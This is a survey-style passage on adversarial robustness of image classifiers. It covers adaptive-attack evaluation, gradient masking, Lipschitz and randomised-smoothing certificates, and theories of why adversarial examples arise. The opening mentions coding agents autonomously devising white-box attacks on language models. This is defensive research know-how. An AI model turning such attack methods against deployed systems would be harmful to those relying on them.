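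These scores are also more than a year old, and coding agents have improved a lot since then. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help devised new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed every one of more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that every new defence should be tested against at least this kind of automated search. It doesn't test image classifiers, but its results suggest that the 2020 view that people must design adaptive attacks by hand is out of date.

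### What a sound evaluation requires

Testing a defence first requires an adaptive attack on the finished version. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack. A 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), also includes using varied attacks and showing that each has converged, meaning that running it longer would make no difference. Variety matters because similar attacks tend to fail together.

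Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence may be hiding its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

The ensemble based on error-correcting codes showed the third sign. It was still nearly 40% accurate against attacks with a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey. No classifier can tell ten classes apart from identical grey squares, so the attack must have been failing. The defence's creators had presented the same results as evidence that it didn't hide the gradient.

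Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking in models with no rounding, compression or other step that blocks the gradient. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring how much a network masks its gradients, not just whether it does.

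Another check tests the attack itself. The evaluator retrains the network's last layer so that every picture has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack. An attack that can't find these planted examples is too weak. The original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" passed this check only 60% of the time when Zhang and colleagues tried it.

AutoAttack remains the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes, but it is only a starting point. Its creators had tested it on four of the thirteen defences in the 2020 audit. It only partly succeeded against two of them, both of which the adaptive attacks broke completely. Evaluators also cannot apply it directly to many detectors.

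Other researchers also need working code to test a defence. Carlini and colleagues began with 211 papers whose code was public, but could get the defences from only 46 to run. They spent a few hours on each, and most failures came from outdated libraries or missing instructions. Anyone who wants to check the remaining defences would have to rebuild them first.

### Is it worth making attacks harder?

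Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence does not make a network more robust if it only makes adversarial examples harder to find. In their example, a network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is right for robust accuracy, which depends on whether an adversarial example exists. But real attackers have limited time and money, so a company worried about fraud may reasonably also care how much of each an attack requires.

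It matters to such a company whether a defence makes the attacker pay once or for every attack. A fee or a limit on queries makes each new attack more expensive. Hiding the gradient mainly adds the cost of working out a way around it, and once someone publishes a method, others can reuse it. Finding a method is also getting cheaper. In the March 2025 tests, an agent's attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. Averaging over randomness adds to the cost of every attack, but a white-box attacker pays only for computing time on their own machine.

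Randomisation is easier to justify against attackers who can only send queries. According to Tramèr and colleagues, two well-known query attacks do poorly against randomised defences unless the attacker adapts them. But randomness can cause errors without any attack. One of the thirteen defences mislabelled unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the defence mislabelled it.

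A defence that hides the gradient also makes robustness harder to measure. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) notes that it isn't easy to tell whether a defence has removed adversarial examples or only made them harder to find. A developer who wrongly concludes that they are gone may trust the network with decisions it can't safely make. Limiting queries makes attacks harder without creating this problem, because the developer can still test the network with full access to its gradients.

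## Can sensitivity be limited in every direction at once, with proof?

Certified defences can prove that a prediction is safe, which testing with attacks can't do. With each prediction they return a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation in any direction can change the label. This guarantee covers every attack within that radius, including those that nobody has invented yet.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

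If a network's scores have a Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation δ moves the list of scores by a length of at most L‖δ‖. To change the prediction, the attacker has to close the margin M between the top score and a rival. The shortest way to do that is to lower the top score by M/2 and raise the rival by M/2, which moves the list of scores by a length of

√((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2.

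The attacker therefore needs L‖δ‖ to be at least M/√2, and no perturbation shorter than

M ÷ (√2 · L)

can change the prediction.

With a margin of 0.6, the certified radius is 0.42 if L is 1, which is most of the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If L is 100, the radius is 0.0042, just over one brightness step in a single colour value. The network's forward pass already gives the margin, so once L is known, the certificate takes almost no extra computation.

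Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 on it, but the margin shrank to zero within a distance of about 0.07. By the formula, that network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 103. On the same image, a network with a constant of 1 had a margin of only 0.34, which was enough to certify a radius of about 0.24.

### Why an ordinary network gets a useless bound

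Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) point out in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. An upper bound is easier to compute. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, a ReLU's is 1, and the whole network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, so a margin of 10 guarantees a radius of only 0.007.

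The product of the layers' maximum stretch factors is usually too high, because it assumes that every layer stretches the perturbation by its maximum. For example, suppose two layers each double lengths along one direction and leave perpendicular directions unchanged. If the direction doubled by the first layer comes out perpendicular to the one doubled by the second, the two layers together at most double the length of any perturbation, but the product is 4.

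ul Abdeen and colleagues calculated bounds for several networks. An ordinary MNIST network had a bound of 140.6, while one that they trained to keep the bound low had 9.8 and slightly better accuracy. On ImageNet, three training methods meant to limit the constant of a ResNet-18 still gave bounds between about 52,500 and 195,600. Even with the lowest of these, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of about a thirtieth of one brightness step in a single value.

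Better estimates can raise the certified radius only so far. The ResNet-56 loses its margin within 0.07, so no method could certify a larger radius without changing the network itself.

### Layers that preserve length

The usual solution is to give every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that the product is 1 at any depth. An orthogonal matrix does this because all its singular values are 1. It rotates or reflects its input without stretching or shrinking it in any direction.

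Brau and colleagues describe several ways to train such matrices. Parseval networks, an early design, add a penalty to the loss that pushes each weight matrix towards orthogonality. The trained matrices are only close to orthogonal, so the bound isn't guaranteed. Most later designs train unconstrained numbers and convert them into a suitable matrix whenever the network runs. For example, exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. If θ is 2×2, the result is a rotation whose angle is the difference between θ's two off-diagonal entries. These conversions guarantee the bound but add computation to every training step.

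A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have tiny margins, in which case its certificates are correct but their radii are close to zero. Developers therefore train with a loss that keeps pushing the correct class's score up until its margin exceeds √2 times the radius they want.

### The absolute-value problem

Keeping the product low can also stop a network from representing simple functions. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, showed this with |x|, whose constant is 1 because it never changes faster than its input. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In the ℓ∞ norm, this network's first layer has a constant of 1 and its second a constant of 2, so the product is 2. Huster and colleagues prove that no ReLU network can compute |x| with a product below 2.

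The gap widens for functions that change direction more often. By their theorem, a zigzag line with slopes of +1 and −1 and nine turns has a true constant of 1 but a bound of at least 10, so its certificates would be at least ten times too small.

They saw signs of the problem on MNIST. Penalising the product enlarged the certified region at first, but a stronger penalty lowered clean accuracy without certifying more. Adding layers helped little. The same pattern appeared on the training images, so the networks seem to have been too restricted to fit the data.

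Huster and colleagues also showed that a low Lipschitz constant doesn't rule out large certificates. They constructed a classifier whose score is +1 or −1 at each known image, depending on its class, and fades to zero with distance. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 away in the ℓ2 norm, so such a classifier could have a certified radius of 2.29 on all of these. It would probably do badly on new images, since it only memorises the known ones. They called for networks that could represent any function with a given Lipschitz constant.

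Later designs came closer by replacing the ReLU, which reduces the ℓ2 length of a list of values whenever it sets a negative one to zero. GroupSort sorts the values within small groups, which changes their order but not the list's ℓ2 length. To compute |x| this way, the first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, and sorting puts the larger one first. The second layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Each layer has an ℓ2 constant of exactly 1. If a ReLU replaces the sorting, and the second layer adds the two values before dividing by √2, the result is only half of |x|.

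According to Brau and colleagues, theorists have since proved that both GroupSort networks and ReLU networks with residual shortcuts can approximate any function with a given Lipschitz constant. These proofs cover functions with a single output, and the question is still open for functions that output a list of class scores.

### LipNeXt

Until recently, most networks of this kind had no more than 32 million weights. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained versions with one billion and two billion weights.

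An ordinary training step adds a correction to a weight matrix, which would spoil its orthogonality. LipNeXt multiplies the matrix by a small rotation instead. Its optimiser computes the gradient, removes the part that would break orthogonality, and turns the rest into a small matrix A whose exponential is a rotation:

new matrix = old matrix × exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Large networks learn in small steps, so A is small and the first three to five terms are usually enough. Leaving out the rest causes slight errors, which the optimiser removes after each pass through the training data by setting every singular value back to 1.

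Convolutions are harder to keep orthogonal. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on one channel at a time preserves all lengths only if it has a single non-zero entry, equal to +1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. It shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. LipNeXt's activation takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the values and leaves the rest unchanged, which builds in the function that Huster and colleagues identified as a problem.

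Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least that size. The next table compares LipNeXt with three earlier designs on CIFAR-10. The largest radius, 108/255, is about 0.42, the value used in the first example.

| CIFAR-10 network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
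|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

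Extra training images raised certified accuracy more than extra weights did. Adding generated images to the training of the 256-million-weight LipNeXt raised its certified accuracy at 72/255 from 58.8% to 68.0%. Doubling its weights then added only 0.6 points. The larger network's main advantage over BRONet is higher clean accuracy.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, so each has its own clean accuracy.

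| ImageNet network | Weights | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

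The improvement is large at a radius of 1, but at 36/255 the two-billion-weight LipNeXt certifies only half a point more than BRONet. BRONet was trained with generated images, however, and LipNeXt was not. LipNeXt is still much less accurate than an ordinary network on unaltered photographs. The ordinary ImageNet network in RobustBench's tables labels 76.52% of them correctly, almost 20 points more than the best LipNeXt.

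### A majority vote under noise

Sutton and colleagues found that random noise rarely changes a label that an attack can change. Randomised smoothing turns this tolerance into a guarantee. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network, and returns the label with the most votes.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation shorter than

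R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the winner. Here p_A is the winning class's share of the votes and p_B is the runner-up's, both over all possible noise. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the vote splits 90 to 10, the radius is 0.64. If it splits 99 to 1, the radius is 1.16.

The proof works by finding the worst possible network. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction. Among all networks that assign class A to 90% of the original cloud, the one that assigns A to the smallest share of the shifted cloud has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. This boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations from the original cloud's centre, a distance of 0.64, so any shorter shift leaves more than half of the cloud on A's side. Every other network that meets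 the 90% condition assigns A to at least as much of the shifted cloud, so A still wins there too.

This argument applies to networks of any size or design. Smoothing is nevertheless closely related to the Lipschitz approach. Brau and colleagues note that if p is a class's vote share, Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any network. Averaging over the noise limits the sensitivity, so the individual layers don't need to be constrained.

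Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so the defender estimates them from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph, and certified only 500 photographs. Their settings allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even when the vote is unanimous, the defender can't prove that the winner's share is 100%, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

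Hu and colleagues argue that a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. This seems too strict, because lowering the chance to one in a million with the same 100,000 copies would reduce the cap only from 3.8σ to about 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depends little on how low this chance is set. The computing time smoothing needs is a more serious objection.

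More noise allows larger certificates but makes the pictures harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3, choosing the best noise level for each radius. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) improved on such results by using a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before an off-the-shelf classifier labels it. The proof covers the denoiser and classifier together, a guarantee that the purifiers whose robustness was in doubt did not have. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports further gains from training the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors.

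In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tried to avoid using one noise level for every picture by having a second smoothed network choose a level for each. The proof requires that choice to stay the same throughout the neighbourhood of the picture, so the final radius is the smaller of the radius for the noise level and the radius for the label. These are their ImageNet results with 10,000 noisy copies per picture.

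| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The zero in the first row comes from the cap. With 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.2σ, or 1.6 at σ = 0.5. Dual smoothing covers the whole range with one system, but the fixed noise level of 0.5 does better at every radius up to 1.5. Sun and colleagues emphasise dual smoothing's gains over an earlier method that also adapts the noise.

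At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies 52.4% of photographs and LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. The two are much closer on CIFAR-10, where smoothing certifies 57.0% at a radius of 0.5 and the best LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at a radius of 0.42. That LipNeXt model's clean accuracy is also about six points higher than smoothing's.

Smoothing requires extra computation each time it runs because it classifies many noisy copies of each picture. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, certifying one picture took 14 seconds with a fixed noise level and 23 seconds with dual smoothing. A prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds, but it gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote among the copies was too close.

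The speed difference matters most when a network has to label every pixel, for example to find the road in a street scene. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built a network for this task with a known Lipschitz constant. At a radius of 0.1, it certified 81.8% of pixels in about a tenth of a second per picture, while smoothing certified 83.1% but took about a minute. At a radius of 0.17, smoothing certified 84.8% and the Lipschitz network 77.3%. Massena and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz networks suit systems that must respond in real time, while smoothing does better when there is plenty of computing time.

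### Checking every case

Formal verification tries to prove that no perturbation of a given image within a given budget changes a trained network's label. Each ReLU is either on or off, and the network is linear once the state of every ReLU is fixed, so a solver can check one combination of states at a time. If 100 ReLUs could be either on or off within the budget, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. Good solvers rule out many of these together, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

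According to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods could handle networks with about 100,000 units by 2019, but only if special training had restricted what those networks could represent. Most verifiers now solve an easier problem by computing a set that contains every output the network could produce, plus some it could not. If every output in this set gives the same label, the proof holds. Otherwise, the verifier returns "unknown".

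The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, shows how the extra outputs arise. If x lies between −1 and 1, each of the two units outputs a value between 0 and 1. A verifier that tracks only these ranges computes a range of 0 to 2 for their sum. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never both positive. If the label changes at 1.5, the verifier can't certify the prediction even though it is safe. Such errors can build up from layer to layer. Tracking how the units depend on each other reduces the errors but takes more computation.

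Some developers train a network so that a particular verifier will succeed on it. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with the strongest such method they tested, using the same small network design for both. Smoothing certified more CIFAR-10 images at all but the smallest radii. The other method had restricted its network so heavily that many weights were zero. Verification is still hard to scale. Massena and colleagues note that even the field's main competition uses only simple pixel-labelling networks with fewer than a million weights.

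A verifier checks a network's robustness but doesn't improve it. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, a complete verifier would mostly confirm the vulnerabilities that attacks had already found. The advantage of verification over the other two approaches is that it can work directly with an ℓ∞ budget.

### Converting an ℓ2 guarantee into an ℓ∞ one

The certified accuracies for LipNeXt and smoothing are for the ℓ2 norm, while the most common robustness test uses ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ attacker can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to b, so the perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of up to b√3,072, or about 55b. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore guarantees robustness on these images only for ℓ∞ budgets up to about r/55.

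A radius of 36/255 guarantees that the prediction stays the same when each value changes by up to 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness step. The usual attack budget is 8/255, 12 times as large. A radius of 108/255 guarantees only 1.95/255. The reduction from radius to per-value guarantee is greater for ImageNet pictures because they have more values. For them, a radius of 1 guarantees 0.66/255, and the usual budget is 4/255.

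On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to cover every perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Dual smoothing certified 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75, while the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench labels 75.28% correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255. The true difference in robustness may be smaller, because 8.8% is a lower bound and 75.28% is an upper bound. Still, these ℓ2 certificates offer very little to a defender who needs proof of robustness at 8/255.

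The ℓ2 guarantee is broader when only a few values change. For example, a radius of 36/255 covers a change of almost 36 brightness steps in a single value.

### Stable predictions can be wrong

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the margin is large and so is the certified radius. Certified accuracy leaves out such errors because the evaluator has the true labels, which aren't available when the system is in use.

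A defender can sometimes use a certificate to prove that an attack didn't change the prediction, even though the certificate doesn't reveal whether anyone altered the picture. Suppose the picture that arrives has a certified radius of 0.42, and the attacker could have changed it by at most 0.3. The original then lies within the certified distance, so the classifier must give both pictures the same label. If the radius is only 0.1, the defender has no such assurance and could send the picture to a person instead.

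### Attention layers and faulty certifiers

Transformers, which underlie most language models and many recent image classifiers, are difficult to certify through a Lipschitz constant. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input together to compare them, then use the results to weight other parts of the same input. A product like x · x changes faster as x grows, so no single constant limits its rate of change over all inputs, and the same is true of a standard attention layer. Pixel values have a limited range, so a finite bound exists for real pictures, but it may be far too large to be useful.

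Researchers have designed attention layers with a known Lipschitz constant, for example by comparing parts of the input through their distance instead of their product. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these designs more useful for stabilising training than for certification. LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformers but leaves out attention. Smoothing can be applied to transformers because it treats the network as a black box, and the classifiers in Sun and colleagues' tests were transformers.

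The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but a certifier is a program that rounds numbers and may contain bugs. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of GloRo, a method for training and certifying networks with a bounded constant. The auditors found exploitable flaws in its reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples within that radius were very common.

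One common source of error is the power method, which estimates a layer's largest singular value by repeated multiplication. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the estimated Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 32 layers, the radius comes out about 38% too large. Gram iteration approaches the true value from above, so stopping early makes the radius too small and the guarantee still holds. LipNeXt doesn't need these estimates, but it trains with low-precision numbers, so its guarantee depends on how close the stored matrices stay to orthogonal.

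## Why do trained networks have these directions, and could a classifier be free of them?

Networks with random weights are provably sensitive, and ordinary training doesn't change this. Researchers disagree about why, and some theorists argue that no classifier could be much less sensitive.

### Near-linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these directions to the way developers build networks. Developers favour ReLUs and similar units because they make a network nearly linear, which makes it easy to train, but in a nearly linear function thousands of tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output.

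An RBF network scores an image by its distance from a learned prototype, so its confidence falls as the image moves away from that prototype in any direction. When attacked, one such network mislabelled 55.4% of the altered MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those wrong labels was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. A deep network attacked under the same limit on alterations was 97.6% confident in its mistakes. However, the RBF network was too simple to be very useful, and the more capable variants that resisted attack fitted their training data badly.

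Near-linearity might also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, if every network trained on the same data ends up resembling the same linear classifier. When a deep network and a simple linear one both mislabelled an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The deep network and an RBF network did so only 54.3% of the time.

Linear classifiers aren't always fragile, which is the main difficulty with explaining these directions by linearity alone. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, define classes of images on which linear models have no adversarial examples. So linearity lets small changes add up, but something else must determine which weights a network learns.

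Tanay and Griffin argue that these directions arise because the decision boundary tilts. Suppose one measurement u of an image is +5 for one class and −5 for the other, while another measurement v always stays within 0.001 of zero. A classifier that uses the score u + 1000v labels every such image correctly, because 1000v stays between −1 and 1. But an attacker can flip any label by changing v by 0.007. The large weight on v causes no errors in ordinary tests because photographs hardly vary along v. Tanay and Griffin attribute such weights to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental patterns in its training images.

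### Patterns that people don't use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks learn these patterns because they help predict the label. For labels y of +1 or −1, they call a feature f useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker who stays within the budget can push that average below zero. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not a person could see it.

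Their best evidence comes from training on images with labels that look wrong:

1. Take a training image, such as a frog, and choose another class, such as "ship".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network label the image "ship".
3. Store the image with the label "ship". To a person it is a mislabelled frog.
4. Train a new network on nothing but such images, then test it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

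Ilyas and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 training images so that a classifier assigned them to new classes, then trained a new network on the perturbed images with those classes as labels. When the new classes were chosen at random, the new network labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. In a stricter version, they chose the new classes by a fixed rule, so that every frog got the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible shapes would then get the test images wrong, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new classes.

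This accounts for transfer too, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

Not every adversarial example works this way, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked one CIFAR-10 network and tested the resulting images on four others that differed only in their random starting weights. A perturbation that adds a real ship-like pattern should affect the other networks too, so if they hardly respond, the attack probably exploits a quirk of the first network. In the table, an attack counts as a quirk if it moved the other networks' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between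 the two classes.

| Budget | Share of successful attacks that exploited a quirk |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At the usual budget, shared patterns account for nearly all successful attacks on an ordinary network. The test can't distinguish a useful pattern from a quirk that all five networks share, so it may undercount quirks.

Removing the patterns from the data doesn't reliably remove the weakness, which is a harder problem for Ilyas and colleagues. They also built a training set restricted to the features an adversarially trained network uses, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. The network seemed to have built non-robust features from the supposedly robust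 images.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features are of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of a picture. The researchers regard these features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. A network's brittleness therefore seems to depend on how it learns as well as on its training data.

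### Too many features in too few dimensions

Another explanation is superposition, in which a network represents features with overlapping directions. A layer with 512 outputs has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, one per feature, but networks appear to represent many more features than that. Few features are active in any ordinary image, so the overlaps do little harm. But an attacker can raise many at once. If 1,000 features each overlap with the "cat" direction with a cosine of 0.03, raising each of them by 0.03 raises the reading for "cat" by 0.9.

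*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small linear networks. Each input contained evidence for several classes. The network passed the input through a narrow layer and then had to pick the class with the most evidence. The researchers could recompute the true label after every attack, so they counted only real mistakes. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, but attacks succeeded when it had fewer dimensions.

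The arrangement of the overlaps also determined how often attacks transferred between networks. When the input values were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. The networks learned nearly the same arrangement when the values were strongly correlated, and 98% of attacks transferred.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) showed that toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions became more vulnerable when they packed in more features, and that adversarial training reduced the packing. They suggest that superposition, this overlapping of features, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. If so, robustness unavoidably reduces the number of features a network can represent, because the network has to stop overlapping them.

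The evidence from real networks is weaker. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to split a layer's output into separate features. It worked better on robust ImageNet networks than on ordinary ones, which suggests that the robust ones have less superposition. But nobody knows how to change the superposition in a real network directly to test the effect on its robustness.

Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the class scores, then used the overlaps in that layer to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects when the layer had two outputs, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten outputs, so overlap in that layer can't be the whole cause of adversarial examples. The researchers claim only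 that superposition is enough to create them, and say other causes may matter more in some networks.

They also derived a formula for the best attack on their linear networks, and PGD's perturbations matched it closely. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this formula is the gradient of the gap between two scores, which a linear classifier has whether or not its features overlap, so the formula doesn't show that superposition causes the weakness.

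These accounts are compatible because they explain different things. A network may learn faint patterns because they help it classify the training data, it may store them in overlapping directions because it has more features than dimensions, and an attacker may be able to add up their effects because the network's units are nearly linear.

### Everything a network labels "cat"

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause in the whole space of possible pictures. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all inputs that the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. Then they measure how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio:

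(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²).

Here D is the number of input values, and the λs are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, it is about 1.5, since most of the variation lies along one direction.

| Set of pictures, for one class | Participation ratio | Largest possible |
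|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 10 | 3,072 |
| Inputs an ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepts | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Inputs the most robust CIFAR-10 networks accept | about 250 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet photographs | about 20 | 150,528 |
| Inputs an ordinary ImageNet network accepts | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

Another estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 for CIFAR-10 photographs, at least 500 for the ordinary network and about 150 for the most robust networks. CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, behaved like the ordinary networks. The set of inputs it matched to a meaningless string of letters was as large as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

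Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently accept exponentially many inputs that people would reject. A set that extends in almost every direction should also pass close to any given picture. To make this precise, they replace the set with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in the space of pictures. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about

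(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each of these directions adds 1/6. The second term is the distance left over in the ellipsoid's own directions when it is too small to reach the picture. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small, and in simulations it falls to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions.

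The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets that lie further from random pictures. Both predictions held across 18 networks. Samples from most of the sets looked like noise, but some from the most robust networks, and from the classes whose sets had the fewest dimensions, looked recognisably like a horse, a dog or a deer.

### An explanation or a restatement?

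Strictly speaking, the set of pictures that a network classifies with over 90% confidence has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. If the network gives a picture 95% confidence, a small enough change in any direction leaves the confidence above 90%. The set of pictures that people call cats also has all 3,072 dimensions, since a cat photograph with faint noise still shows a cat. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across directions. The comparison with photographs is between everything a network would accept and a small selection of what people would accept.

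The sampling method also partly determines the result. Each sample is random noise that a targeted attack has pushed into the class. If a small push is enough, the sample is still nearly pure noise, and a million samples of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The ordinary network's 3,060 may therefore reflect little more than short pushes. Robust accuracy also measures how far an attack has to push, so we would expect it to correlate with the participation ratio.

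The toy model's distances are also too large for adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while a perturbation that uses the whole 8/255 budget has a length of at most 1.74. The formula gives a squared distance of about 470 for 250 dimensions, hardly less than the 509 it gives for 20. Yet even the most robust networks fail on about a quarter of test images under attacks within the 8/255 budget.

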